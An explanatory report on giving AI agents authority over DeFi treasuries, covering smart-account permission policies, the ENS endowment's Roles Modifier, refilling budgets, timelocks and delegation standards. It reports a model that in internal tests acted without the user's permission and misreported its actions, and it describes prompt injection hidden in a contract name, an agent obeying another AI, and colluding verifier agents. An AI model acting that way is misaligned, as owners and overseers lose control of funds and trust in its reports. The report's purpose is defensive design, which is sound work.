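# Giving AI agents authority over DeFi funds: permission policies, trust ratings and failures

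## How a protocol gives an AI agent power over its funds

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, such as lending, trading and asset management, that run on public blockchains as programs called smart contracts. A smart contract holds assets and executes its rules automatically whenever it receives a valid call. A DeFi protocol is a set of smart contracts that offers one such service. Some protocols, and some organisations that keep money in them, now let AI agents trade or move funds on their behalf. An AI agent here is software that uses a language model to choose actions and tools to carry them out.

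It is hard to say how much money such agents control. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; figures updated to September 2026) sorts 855 crypto projects by their public descriptions and places 185 in a category for agents that trade or manage portfolios autonomously. But a project's description is weak evidence of what its software does, and the market value of its token does not show how much money people have entrusted to its agent.

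A smart contract has no access to an agent's reasoning. It receives the caller's address, a four-byte code that selects a function, the function's arguments and any money attached to the call. This data is the same whether the model proposed a sale after a sound comparison of prices or because a stranger talked it into selling. Nor can anyone currently prove in advance that the model will choose well. Engineers can verify a simple rule-based trading bot against its specification, but *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that current proof systems do not extend to a language model with 13 billion parameters. The owner of the funds therefore has to write rules about callers, calls and the state of the chain, which a contract can check.

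That owner is often a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose token holders vote on what its contracts and treasury do. Its contracts may depend on an oracle, a service that supplies prices or other outside data to a smart contract. Control over the funds starts with a private key, a secret number that produces signatures for one blockchain address. An ordinary Ethereum account needs only that signature to authorise a transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 papers, systems and standards, calls this kind of authority a "bearer asset" because whoever holds the key has control. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract and can check rules before it acts. Its owner can issue a session key, a limited signing key that the account accepts only for stated actions and a stated time. The owner can revoke that key without moving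 the funds to a new address.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a DAO's treasury holds ether and the dollar-pegged token USDC, and its agent is allowed to exchange one for the other. Ether trades at 3,000 USDC, and the agent is about to sell 10 ether.

The agent first reads data, such as the treasury's balances, prices from exchanges and oracles, and perhaps forum posts about the DAO's plans. Any of these can be out of date or false. An attacker who briefly moves the price on a thinly traded market can distort an oracle that follows it, as happened at the trading platform Mango Markets. Text that the agent reads can also contain instructions meant for it (prompt injection). Nothing has reached the blockchain yet, so if someone notices the problem, the agent can read again from other sources. Otherwise, every later step can work correctly and still carry out a bad trade.

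Next the model proposes the sale. It may get a limit wrong, confuse a token with another of the same name, or misjudge the market, but a bad proposal can be rejected before any funds move.

Software then turns the proposal into a transaction that specifies an exact contract address, function and arguments. USDC amounts have six decimal places and ether amounts eighteen, so software that mixes up the two is wrong by a factor of a trillion. The software also fills in the least amount that the treasury will accept, say 29,700 USDC, one per cent below the expected 30,000. Alqithami describes a worse failure, in which a compromised software library adds a second call after a person has reviewed the transaction, such as one that gives a stranger's address the right to take tokens later. The operator can still discard the transaction until someone signs it.

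A policy then checks the transaction. Depending on the wallet, a signing service can apply the policy on its own servers and refuse to sign, or a smart account can apply it on the blockchain after the agent has signed. Under ERC-4337, the dominant Ethereum standard for smart accounts, the agent signs a request, a relay service submits it to a shared contract, and that contract calls the account's validation code. The action runs only if the code accepts it. Money can still move by mistake if the policy has a gap or if the blockchain's state changes between the check and the execution, which is called state drift.

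The signature authorises the proposed transaction. A thief who has copied the key can sign anything the key covers, which for an ordinary account is everything. A signed transaction is also hard to revoke, because anyone with a copy can submit it. The owner of an ordinary account can try to void it by getting another transaction with the same sequence number onto the chain first, but may be too late.

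Finally, the contract executes the sale. Before that, the transaction usually waits in a public queue, where other traders can read it. One of them may sell ether just before the treasury does, let the treasury sell at the lowered price, and then buy the ether back for less. This is called a sandwich attack. The minimum of 29,700 USDC limits the treasury's loss to 300 USDC against the expected price. If the sale would bring in less than the minimum, the contract reverts, which cancels every change the transaction made, and the treasury loses only the fee for the computation. Such a requirement on a transaction's result is called a post-condition. If the minimum were set to zero, the same attack could take a large part of the 30,000 USDC.

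A transaction cannot be reversed once the network has finalised it, so execution is the last point at which a bad one can be stopped cheaply. Afterwards, the DAO can buy ether back at the current price or ask the recipient to return the money. Alqithami adds a stage in which the agent compares the outcome with what it intended. This is sensible, but it can only limit further damage.

### Three decisions

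A protocol has to answer three questions about an agent: who it is and how good its record is, which actions it may take at all, and whether each trade is acceptable at that price and time.

The treasury's sale shows why a protocol should keep these separate. An agent with an excellent record can still propose selling 10 ether for 15,000 USDC. The sale may well satisfy the agent's permissions, because the exchange, function and amount are all allowed, but it still loses half the ether's value. Conversely, an unknown agent can do little harm with 100 USDC.

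Xia and colleagues write permission as a function,

P : A × T × S → {allow, deny},

which takes an agent from the set A, a transaction from the set T and the current state of the blockchain from the set S, and returns a verdict. The state belongs in the formula because limits run out. The same agent may send the same transaction successfully in the morning and fail in the afternoon, when it has used up its allowance or its session key has expired.

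In this model an agent consists of an identifier, its keys, a list of declared capabilities, a reference to its AI model and a degree of autonomy. The definition doesn't include a track record. A contract can take past performance into account only if someone has recorded it on the blockchain, which is the purpose of public rating registries such as ERC-8004. Declared capabilities ("DeFi trading", for example) can't replace a track record because they only describe what the agent offers to do. If a contract treated them as permissions, agents could set their own permissions.

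Permission can be identity-based or capability-based. With identity-based permission, the contract stores the address of an approved manager and accepts whatever that address sends. Capability-based permission covers only specific actions. For example, the agent's key might work only for the swap function of one exchange, with the treasury as recipient, up to 10 ether a day until the end of the month. An agent's capability policy is the machine-checked list of what it may do. It usually contains an allowlist, which names the permitted contracts, functions or recipients and excludes everything else, and a budget, which caps the value that the agent may spend or lose in a period or session.

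A smart account needs both identity and permissions, because it must recognise a key before it can look up what the key may do. Xia and colleagues say that permissions cannot function without identity. An address is enough identity for this purpose, and the account does not need a record of who runs the agent or how it has performed. Before an action executes, the account makes a delegation check, which tests whether the caller's authority comes from the owner and whether it covers the action. A purely identity-based system omits the second test.

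The argument for capabilities is that they limit the damage when an agent goes wrong. An attacker who deceives an agent with a narrow policy gains only the actions on its list, rather than everything the contract lets an approved manager do. But writing the policy takes work, because someone has to foresee every action the agent will legitimately need, and rules on a blockchain are slow to change when strategies and markets do. Alqithami expects this rigidity to push users towards looser arrangements.

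Smart accounts also cost more to set up, though this seems the lesser objection. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 381,489 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) to create a simple one, about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer. For a treasury, that is a trivial one-off expense. Since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, an ordinary account can also adopt contract code, which Shen and colleagues note gives an agent limited, revocable authority instead of a bare private key. However, Xia and colleagues report a security analysis that found new routes of attack where this feature interacts with ERC-4337.

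### Levels of control

The crudest arrangement is to give the agent the private key of an ordinary account. Alqithami treats this as the case to avoid. The key grants every permission at once, so everything in the account could be lost. Alqithami instead sets out five levels, starting with an agent that can only read.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | Read the blockchain and report | False or stale data misleads the person who acts on the report |
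| Intent generation | Propose and simulate transactions, which a person signs | The person approves a misleading proposal |
| Delegated execution | Act alone within limits in a smart account's code | Gaps or bugs in the policy |
| Autonomous signing | Obtain signatures without a person's approval of each action | Compromise of the agent or of the signing system |
| Multi-agent workflow | Propose, verify or execute as one of several agents, under a quorum | Collusion among the agents |

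For applications that manage significant value, Alqithami recommends starting with intent generation or delegated execution. Intent generation relies on human approval, which is a weaker safeguard than it seems. In one of Alqithami's scenarios, a manipulated agent sends its approver many harmless transactions until the approver stops reading closely, then sends a similar one with a different destination. Alqithami names no case in which this happened, but people often click through dialog boxes without reading them.

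Delegated execution has no approver, and Alqithami makes a stronger claim for it, "bounded loss under compromise". If an attacker takes over the agent, the limits in the account's code still hold because they don't depend on the agent's software. With a limit of 100 USDC a day, one of Alqithami's examples, an attacker who controls the agent for 30 days before anyone revokes the key can spend at most 3,000 USDC, however much the account holds. In general, the maximum loss is the daily limit times the number of days until the key is revoked or expires. A limit on each transaction doesn't bound the loss without a daily limit, because the attacker can repeat the transaction. A budget that refills, as in the ENS endowment's policy, bounds the loss only over a given period.

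This argument is based on how the code works, not on measurement, and it holds only for what the policy counts. Alqithami gives the example of an allowlist that names a trusted contract but not the permitted functions. The agent may then call a function nobody had in mind, such as one that approves a stranger to withdraw tokens. The withdrawal happens later and does not count against the budget. The policy is also a program, with bugs of its own.

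A spending cap does not always measure the damage an agent can do. An agent that withdraws a small amount of collateral from a loan can push the loan over its liquidation threshold, and the owner then pays a penalty on a much larger position. An agent can also do damage by changing a protocol's settings, which involves no spending. A cap is therefore a good measure for a swap or a payment with a fixed recipient and a daily limit, but it becomes less informative the further an action's effects extend beyond the amount moved.

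With autonomous signing, much of the policy moves off the blockchain. One technique splits the key into shares, so that several parties must cooperate to produce a signature. Another keeps the key in isolated hardware that signs only after a policy check. In both cases the agent never holds the whole key, and the operator can use more complex rules than would be practical in a contract, such as simulating each transaction or raising an alarm when the agent's behaviour changes. But the owner has to trust the people who run the signing system, and a single break-in that reaches the agent, the policy and the signer would leave the funds unprotected. Alqithami therefore insists on a switch that can stop signing immediately. The survey is not quite consistent about how much freedom an agent has at this level, a difference that matters greatly to the owner of the money. It describes full authority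 under a policy in one place and broad authority with minimal limits on individual transactions in another.

In a multi-agent workflow, one agent proposes an action, others verify it and vote, and a deliberately simple executor carries out what the quorum approves. This helps only if the verifiers are independent. One party may secretly control several of them (Sybil identities), and verifiers that run on the same language model may make the same errors even without colluding.

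Alqithami compared the documentation of 20 systems and found such policy controls in nearly all the mature ones. LangChain Web3 and AutoGPT Crypto, two frameworks for building agents, could sign transactions but had no documented policy controls. Alqithami acknowledges that the comparison records only whether a control exists, not how good it is.

### Three sources of harm

A harmful transaction can come from an attacker who deceives the agent, from a mistake, or from a model that exceeds its mandate unprompted. These transactions may look identical on the blockchain, but the remedies differ.

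An attacker can deceive an agent through anything it reads. In another of Alqithami's scenarios, an attacker deploys a contract with an instruction to transfer funds hidden in the contract's name. An agent that looks up the contract reads the name with the rest of the data and may treat it as an order, much as the trading assistant Bankr took orders from another AI. Alqithami prefers defences built into the surrounding software, which don't rely on the model to resist deception. The software keeps outside text separate from instructions, accepts proposals only in a fixed format (asset, amount, destination, deadline), and blocks risky calls unless an independent check passes.

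Mistakes can cause losses without an attacker. The agent may rely on an assumption that no longer holds, or the people who set up the system may have got a number wrong. Xia and colleagues mention an oracle misconfiguration at the DeFi protocol Moonwell that cost $1.78 million. A proposed code change to the affected component listed an AI tool as co-author, but Moonwell's report on the incident did not blame AI-generated code. The case is therefore better evidence of how much a wrong setting can cost than of the danger of AI agents.

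A model may also exceed its mandate when nobody has misled it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant for ChatGPT and Codex, after internal tests. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that in these tests the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done.

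Alqithami groups mistaken assumptions with drifting goals, since neither requires an attacker, but a treasury's owner needs different defences against each. Better data and a trial period with small sums should reduce honest mistakes. An agent that oversteps and then misreports its actions undermines any control that relies on its reports, so the owner needs to check its transactions on the blockchain itself. Filters against injected text help with neither problem. A limit in the account's code applies whatever the cause, but an agent with poor judgement can still lose its whole budget without breaking a rule.

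## The ENS endowment's permission policy

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets people register readable names, such as those ending in .eth, for blockchain addresses. Its token holders form the ENS DAO, which set up an endowment in March 2023 and chose an outside firm, karpatkey (now kpk), to invest it. In July 2026 the endowment held about $65 million in ether and stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency), according to a governance proposal by katherine.eth, *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*. karpatkey lends and swaps these assets, and stakes ether (locks it up to help secure the network in return for a reward). But the firm has no key to the account, so it submits transactions to a contract, which executes only those that match a policy the DAO has approved.

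karpatkey's managers are people. The contract recognises them only by a blockchain address, however, and an AI agent can have one too. Gnosis Guild, which develops the contract, names an "AI agent" among the possible holders of a role, alongside an independent treasury manager. kpk's *Unstacked* (2025) describes an extension with which a manager can pass part of its own authority to "automated agents". These agents cannot together exceed the manager's permissions, but the treasury's owner does not vote on each of them.

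The DAO's investment policy, *[6.46] [Social] 2026 Endowment Investment Policy Update*, reports that the arrangement has so far returned more than $8 million after fees with no loss of principal. But this record reflects karpatkey's judgement as well as its permissions. Unlike an attacker who controls an agent, a firm that wants to keep its client has no reason to look for the most damaging trade the contract would accept.

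### How the Roles Modifier checks a call

The endowment's account is a Safe, a widely used smart account. The owner of a Safe can enable modules, contracts that can make the Safe execute transactions without the owner's signature. karpatkey uses one of these modules, the Zodiac Roles Modifier.

Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Introduction* defines three addresses that every Roles Modifier needs. The avatar is the account whose assets the role holders use, here the endowment's Safe. The target is the contract that receives the approved calls, usually the avatar, though it can be another modifier that adds a further check. The owner can create roles, change their permissions and choose their members. For ENS, the Safe is also the owner, as ENS DAO's *[EP 5.12] [Executable] Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* explains. karpatkey therefore cannot widen its own permissions.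 Only whoever controls the Safe can do that, with a transaction, and until August 2026 this was the DAO, acting through a vote.

A role is a set of permissions that one or more addresses can hold. Each permission specifies a contract and a function, and it can add conditions on the function's arguments. These conditions form a tree whose leaves are simple comparisons, such as whether a number is below a limit or an address equals the avatar's. Higher in the tree, "And" requires every branch below it to pass, and "Or" requires at least one.

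Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* gives an example that uses the ENS endowment's address as the avatar. The example permits one function of the exchange Balancer, for trades between WETH (ether in token form) and the dollar-pegged token DAI. Suppose the manager asks to sell WETH for DAI. The modifier checks that the caller holds the role and that the role covers Balancer's contract and this function. Then it decodes the arguments. The pool must be the WETH/DAI pool, the tokens sold and bought must each be WETH or DAI, and the paying and receiving accounts must both be the avatar. The request meets every condition, so the modifier forwards the call and the Safe makes the swap.

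If a thief with the manager's key sends the same call but names their own wallet as the recipient, the call reverts and the WETH stays in the Safe. The signature is valid and the role, contract, function, pool and tokens are all allowed, but the policy requires the recipient to be the avatar.

A small treasury could write a policy of this kind for an AI agent:

- Supply only USDC to the lending protocol Aave, with the treasury as the account that Aave credits.
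- Withdraw USDC from Aave only to the treasury.
- Swap on one named exchange, only between listed tokens, with the treasury as recipient.
- Approve only Aave and that exchange to take the listed tokens from the treasury.
- Refuse everything else.

*The Smart Contracts Defending Access to Your Funds* (0x9037…24Aa, 2025), by an auditor of ENS's permissions who publishes under a wallet address, uses a simpler version of the Aave rules. The role can supply and withdraw but not borrow, and the token must be USDC. The conditions on accounts are just as necessary, because Aave's supply function lets the caller credit a deposit to someone else. If the rules restricted only the token, a hijacked agent could use this permitted function to give the treasury's USDC to an attacker.

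For swaps, EP 5.12 lists sixteen tokens that karpatkey may sell and seven that it may receive. The seven are dollar stablecoins, WETH and forms of staked ether. karpatkey can therefore sell the reward tokens that lending and trading protocols pay out, but it cannot buy them. More importantly, a thief with karpatkey's key cannot make the endowment buy a worthless token that the thief has just created. But by approving both lists, voters approve 105 pairs at once, some of which may trade in thin markets.

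### How much a refilling budget can lose

None of these rules limits the amount. The Roles Modifier does that with allowances, which are budgets attached to a number in the call, such as the quantity of USDC to sell. According to Gnosis Guild's *Allowances*, each successful call reduces the allowance's balance by the amount used, while a call that reverts leaves it unchanged. The contract adds a fixed refill at the end of every period until the unused balance reaches a ceiling called maxRefill.

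Suppose the refill is $10,000 every 24 hours, and an attacker controls the agent for 60 hours before the owner revokes its role. Multiplying the daily limit by two and a half days gives $25,000. That is too low, because the refills come at fixed times. The attacker can spend the existing balance just before a refill, and 60 hours leave room for three refills, for example after 1, 25 and 49 hours. If maxRefill is also $10,000, the most the attacker can spend is

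$10,000 + 3 × $10,000 = $40,000.

The spending falls in four 24-hour windows, although the attacker has control for only part of the first and the last.

Unused money carries over if the ceiling permits it. With a maxRefill of $30,000, an agent that has been idle for a few days starts with $30,000, and the worst case rises to $60,000. In general,

L = B + nR,

where L is the most an attacker can spend, B the balance at the moment of the takeover, R the refill and n the number of refills before revocation. An owner who sets maxRefill equal to the refill removes the accumulated balance without lowering the daily limit. Faster detection helps as well: 20 hours leave room for only one refill, so the $40,000 becomes $20,000. Setting the period to zero makes the allowance a one-time sum, which suits an agent with a single task.

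The formula measures spending rather than loss, so a $10,000 swap at a fair price uses up the day's allowance even though it costs the treasury almost nothing. If several tokens share a budget, their amounts must also be converted into one unit. Gnosis Guild provides price adapters for this, but a wrong price can then make the budget too large.

Neither EP 5.12 nor the later permission update EP 6.38 lists a spending cap among its changes for karpatkey. If karpatkey's role has no cap, a thief with its key could put the whole endowment through bad trades. A separate module gives a DAO working group a budget of 30 ether for management fees, which refills every 25 days, according to a code review in the forum thread *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO*.

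### What the rules leave open

The most obvious gap is the price, since no condition in the Balancer example covers the minimum amount the treasury will accept. A thief with the manager's key can set that minimum close to zero and profit from a sandwich attack on the treasury's sale. Every argument still passes the policy's checks, and the treasury never sends anything to the thief's address. EP 5.12 added the exchange CoW Swap partly because it protects orders from such attacks, but the manager still chooses the minimum. Tests of Proof-Gated Signing, a check on the transaction that executes, measured how allowlists perform against attacks.

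ENS runs version 2 of the module, but Gnosis Guild's preview documentation for version 3 describes a remedy. An operator called WithinRatio converts two values in a call, such as the amount sold and the minimum received, into the same unit and compares them. This would block the thief's swap as long as the price source is right.

A permitted contract can also change, because many DeFi protocols use a permanent address that forwards calls to replaceable code. After an upgrade, the address and function are the same, so the permission policy accepts the call even if the new code is faulty or malicious. The investment policy includes sensible precautions, but people have to carry them out. It requires audited contracts and a record of more than twelve months for what it calls low-risk strategies, and it relies on real-time alerts for exploits.

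The Roles Modifier's own code can fail. Youngman reports in *Post-Mortem* that on 1 June 2026, attackers used a flaw affecting the Delay and Roles modules to take $1.5 million from users of Gnosis Pay, a payment card service. Gnosis covered the losses. The attack was on card wallets, not the endowment, but it shows why a module that can move funds without the owner's signature deserves at least as much scrutiny as the permissions inside it.

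Permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the small treasury above holds $1 million of staked ether, and its owner lets the agent deposit it at Aave and borrow USDC against it. The agent is already allowed to swap USDC for staked ether, so it can now borrow, buy more staked ether, deposit that and borrow again. If each loan is 70 per cent of the latest deposit, the treasury approaches $3.3 million of staked ether with $2.3 million of debt. A ten per cent fall in the price then costs it about $333,000 instead of $100,000, even if Aave does not liquidate the loan. No single call in this sequence is suspicious. A cap on total borrowing would stop it, but whoever adds the borrowing permission has to foresee how it combines with the existing ones.

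The endowment also has limits written in ordinary language. Its investment policy allows at most 30 per cent of the money in one protocol and requires at least 90 per cent in low-risk strategies. karpatkey publishes monthly reports on its compliance, and the DAO can dismiss it for a breach. Such limits work reasonably well for a firm because it has a reputation and fees to lose. An AI agent has neither, so these limits restrain it much less, and an owner who replaces the firm with an agent needs to put more of them into code.

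A deposit can also pass control of the money to someone else. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.27] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* proposed letting the endowment use vaults that kpk itself manages on the lending protocol Morpho, and ENS DAO's *[EP 6.41] [Executable] Endowment permissions to KPK* proposed two more. The Roles Modifier can check the vault's address and the amount, but not whether a manager should place a client's money in its own product or what happens to the money there. Part of the vaults' management is automated. *Introducing kpk-curated vaults on Morpho* describes an "Exit Agent" that monitors lending markets and withdraws when conditions deteriorate, but does not present it as a language model.

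### What the votes changed

EP 5.12 activated version 2 of the Roles Modifier with a revised policy. Besides the token lists and CoW Swap, the policy added new ways to withdraw staked ether from the protocol Lido. It left out the exchange Uniswap v2, whose pools no longer had enough liquidity, and older versions of the protocols Compound and Stakewise. The vote also revoked token approvals the endowment had given to contracts. Approvals are recorded in the token's own contract, so they remain in force after a DAO removes a protocol from the allowlist, and a flaw in the old protocol could still expose the approved tokens.

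Version 1 stayed active during the transition to avoid disrupting karpatkey's work. The firm could therefore do anything either version allowed, so leaving an action out of version 2 did not necessarily take it away. The DAO disabled version 1 in 2026 through coltron.eth's *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey*. The same vote allowed karpatkey to buy and sell the stablecoin GHO, sell FLUID (a lending protocol's token) and claim rewards from that protocol. It also removed the permission to claim and transfer another token, SPK. coltron.eth's *[EP 6.23] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* had proposed that permission only two updates earlier so that the endowment could collect a free distribution.

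Each of these changes needed a vote, which was the system's main drawback. In ENS DAO's *[EP4.1] [Executable] Approve further actions and strategies for the Endowment*, karpatkey said that its permissions needed regular updates and that it had bundled all the non-urgent ones into one proposal. Bundling reduces the number of votes, but useful changes then have to wait for the next bundle. Even trivial operations needed a vote. In early 2026 the DAO's main wallet did not have enough USDC for payments that token holders had already approved, so coltron.eth, in *[EP 6.32] [Executable] Transfer $2.5M USDC from Endowment to wallet.ensdao.eth*, asked them to vote on moving money from one of the DAO's accounts to another. karpatkey can now make such transfers itself. According to the code review, this is its only permission to transfer funds, and the recipient can only be the DAO's wallet. This seems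 the right way to avoid a recurring vote, because the permission is so narrow that a thief would gain nothing by abusing it.

Voters also have to understand what they approve. A payload, the data that a successful vote executes, consists of encoded addresses, function codes and conditions. EP 5.12 showed the old and new permissions side by side, which helps, but plain-language summaries can be wrong. EP 6.38 first lists permission to "buy and sell GHO/FLUID", but its table only allows FLUID to be sold. A voter who read only the first list would have thought that karpatkey could buy FLUID, a protocol's volatile token, with the endowment's money. kpk itself warns that it is easy to make mistakes when designing permissions for the Roles Modifier.

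The DAO has delegated much of this reading to specialists. In *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, the forum thread on that vote, reviewers published simulations of the draft and of the live payload and confirmed that both had the expected outcome. This guards against a payload that differs from the proposal, but it doesn't test whether the proposal is wise. The firm ThirdGuard also did an independent security review for some updates, though ENS DAO records that karpatkey paid for it. Tally's *[EP 6.38] [Executable] Endowment permissions to karpatkey* (2026) shows 1.22 million votes for the proposal and 0.09 against, with a quorum of one million. Such a near-unanimous vote could mean that the reviewers had settled every doubt, or that few voters examined the proposal. Aave's liquidations of March 2026 give reviewers a reason to ask what the worst permitted update could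 do.

Voting on each change is reasonable for an endowment that adds a few cautious strategies a year. It would be unworkable for an agent that looks for new opportunities every day, and would push the agent's owner towards the looser arrangements that Alqithami expects. kpk's extension is a compromise in which the owner approves a wide outer limit and the manager quickly adjusts narrower permissions inside it. If an attacker takes control of the manager, however, only the outer limit restricts what the attacker can do.

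### Delays and guardians

On 11 August 2026 the ENS DAO gave up direct control of the endowment. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports about 70 per cent support for the change. The Safe's owner is now a timelock, a contract that holds a transaction for a fixed time before anyone can execute it. The code review found that only the ENS Foundation's wallet, which needs three of five signatures, can schedule a transaction. The transaction then waits nine days, during which the ENS Security Council can cancel it. Changing karpatkey's permissions requires such a transaction, so it now takes nine days and does not need a token holder vote.

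karpatkey's own transactions skip the delay, because its module does not need the Safe's owner. This is sensible for routine investment, but it means that the timelock would not stop a thief who stole karpatkey's key. Alex Van de Sande, a co-founder of ENS whose opposition The Defiant's *ENS Tokenholders Hand Endowment Control to a Staffed Foundation* reported, had other objections. The DAO no longer appears anywhere in the chain of control, and the Foundation's spending limits exist only in prose. Moreover, the Council's veto expires in August 2028, and after that only the Foundation can start the process of restoring it. Van de Sande accepts that the veto is real and correctly built until then.

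Spectra, a DeFi protocol, applies delays to the manager as well. Its MetaVaults pool depositors' money, and a curator decides where to invest it. Spectra's *Access Control and Roles* explains that the curator can carry out routine actions immediately through a Roles Modifier. Other actions go through a second contract, the Delay Modifier, which queues them. Guardians inspect the queue and can cancel queued transactions by advancing a counter. A separate accountant reports the vault's value, so the curator cannot hide a loss by changing the share price. The vault's owner can revoke the curator's role or pause the vault.

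A delay can protect far more money than a budget if someone is watching. Suppose again that the guardians need up to 60 hours to notice an attack. With a 72-hour delay, they can cancel every transaction the attacker has queued, whatever its size, while under the daily budget of $10,000 the attacker could take $40,000 in the same time. With a 48-hour delay, the first transactions may execute before anyone reacts. A dishonest guardian could obstruct the vault, but the role is fairly safe to hand out because Spectra gives guardians no power to move funds.

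This works best for rare actions that are hard to undo, such as using a new protocol or changing the permissions themselves. An agent that queues dozens of harmless transactions a day will tire its guardians, just as it would tire a human approver. Routine actions that skip the queue, which may well include swaps, don't get this protection. Delaying swaps is seldom practical because a minimum price that was fair when the agent queued the trade may be far too low three days later.

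## Proposed Ethereum standards for delegated permissions

The ENS endowment's permissions work only with the Roles Modifier. A developer whose agent serves many treasuries would have to write separate code for each wallet's system, so several groups have proposed common formats. These are ERCs (Ethereum Requests for Comments), which are voluntary conventions for contracts and wallets. ERC-7710 covers how an address uses authority that a smart account has delegated to it. ERC-7715 covers how an application or agent requests that authority from a wallet. ERC-8196 describes a wallet for AI agents that executes only what a registered policy allows.

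In April 2026 the official repository still listed *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) and *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) as drafts, whose text can change. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) is Final, which allows corrections of errors but no changes to the rules.

The drafts nevertheless seem to have more software support. The wallet company MetaMask has built ERC-7710 into its smart accounts, and its *Wallet Client actions reference* describes permissions based on ERC-7715 for users of its browser extension. TokenPocket, another wallet, documents the same request method in *Request Execution Permissions*. According to the crypto company Eco's *ERC-7715 session keys 2026*, Coinbase's Smart Wallet has offered permissions based on ERC-7715 since 2024.

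In Cronian's forum thread *ERC-8196* (2026), a developer reported finding no public reference implementation or tests for the proposed standard. He had deployed his own version on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, with a placeholder for the agents' risk scores. Cronian replied that a reference implementation existed and would follow. None of these sources reports how many agents hold such permissions or how much money they control.

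### From request to execution

An agent's request under ERC-7715 specifies the blockchain, the address that will use the permission, the permission's type and size, and rules such as an expiry time. The wallet displays the request, and the user approves or rejects it. If the user approves, the agent can then act while the user is offline. The standard has no fixed list of permission types. Its examples are allowances in ether or in a token. A type such as "swap up to $5,000" would need a further ERC.

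The wallet may grant something different from what the application requested. In one example in *ERC-7715*, an application requests an allowance of 500 million wei (the smallest unit of ether) and forbids any adjustment. The wallet's reply grants 65,536 times as much and marks adjustments as permitted. This is probably an editing slip, and the sum is tiny, but the example shows why both the owner and the agent's software should check what the wallet granted.

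The reply also contains the address of a delegation manager and a block of data called the context. The manager is the contract that will check the agent's authority, and the context is the evidence of that authority that the agent later presents. Under ERC-7710, the agent then calls the manager's `redeemDelegations` function with the context and the action it wants. If the manager accepts the context, it makes the treasury's account carry out the action. An agent can submit several actions together, in which case either all of them execute or none do.

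Ethereum's *ERC-7710* lets whoever writes the manager decide most of the rest, including the format of the context and the restrictions it can contain. In MetaMask's version, a delegation is a signed message that names the grantor and recipient and lists restrictions, which MetaMask calls caveats. The treasury's signers sign the message off-chain and send it to the agent, so they pay no transaction fee to grant authority. MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers* lists ready-made restrictions on contracts, functions, times, token transfers and the number of uses, and developers can write others.

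When the agent uses the delegation, the manager proceeds roughly as follows, according to MetaMask's *Delegation Manager*:

1. It checks that the caller is the address to which the delegation gives authority.
2. It verifies the signature. If the grantor is a smart account, the manager calls the account's own code to do this.
3. It checks that the grantor has not disabled the delegation.
4. It runs each restriction's test on the proposed action.
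5. It makes the treasury's account execute the action.
6. It checks any post-conditions.

The signature on a grant has to be valid at execution, not just when the treasury signed it. In MetaMask's example, an account with one signer makes a grant and then switches to requiring two signatures out of three. The grant stops working because one signature is no longer enough. A treasury that replaces its signers may therefore accidentally cut off its agents.

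The post-conditions can close the price gap in the ENS example. When ether trades at 3,000 USDC, the fair amount for 300 USDC is 0.1 ether, so the treasury could require its ether balance to rise by at least 0.099, one per cent less, whenever the agent sells 300 USDC. But the treasury fixes this minimum when it signs. If ether falls to 2,000 USDC, the fair amount is 0.15 ether, and a sandwich attack can take about a third of it without breaking the rule. If ether rises to 4,000 USDC, the rule blocks every swap at the market price. A restriction that compares the two amounts at the current price, like the Roles Modifier's WithinRatio, would avoid both problems.

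The treasury must also authorise the manager to control its account. A flaw in the manager could therefore expose every account that relies on it, much as the flaw in the Delay and Roles modules exposed Gnosis Pay's users.

### A treasury, agent A and agent B

Suppose the treasury lets agent A swap up to $5,000 of USDC over a week. The delegation allows the agent to call only one function on one exchange, requires the swapped tokens to go to the treasury, caps the total and expires after seven days. The cap needs a custom restriction that reads the amount from the swap's arguments. MetaMask's *Create redelegation* instead gives a swap agent a 5 USDC cap on token transfers, but that cap alone would not control where the tokens go.

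Agent A then passes part of this authority to agent B, limited to $1,000 for one day. A signs a second delegation, which contains a hash of the treasury's delegation to A. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying data changes, so B cannot attach A's grant to a more generous delegation.

To make a swap, B submits both delegations. The manager checks that B is the caller, that the treasury signed the delegation to A and A signed the delegation to B, and that the hash connects the two. It then applies the restrictions in both. According to MetaMask's *Delegation*, a later delegation inherits all earlier restrictions and can only add to them.

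| What B tries | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Swap $400 on the first day | Executes | All pass |
| Swap $1,500 on the first day | Reverts | A's cap on B |
| Swap $400 on the second day | Reverts | A's one-day expiry |
| Swap $400 with B's own wallet as recipient | Reverts | The treasury's rule on recipients |
| Use only the treasury's delegation to A | Reverts | B is not the authorised caller |
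| Swap $400 after others have used $4,800 of A's grant | Reverts | The treasury's cap on A |

The last row requires the restriction to keep a running total for the treasury's delegation. The manager passes the delegation's hash to each restriction, so the restriction can record spending under that hash regardless of which agent makes the swap. Even if A signed ten grants of $1,000, or a single grant to B of $9,000 for a month, the total would still be at most $5,000 in one week, so an attacker who took over A could not spend more by creating more agents.

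To revoke A, the treasury calls the manager's disableDelegation function, which costs a transaction fee. B's delegation is still correctly signed and nobody has disabled it, but B's next swap fails because the manager finds that the treasury's delegation to A is disabled. The treasury does not need to know that B exists. If A revokes B instead, A keeps its own authority. HackQuest's *Redelegator Finance*, a hackathon entry, applies the same design to a chain of several agents and describes disabling the first grant as a "kill-switch".

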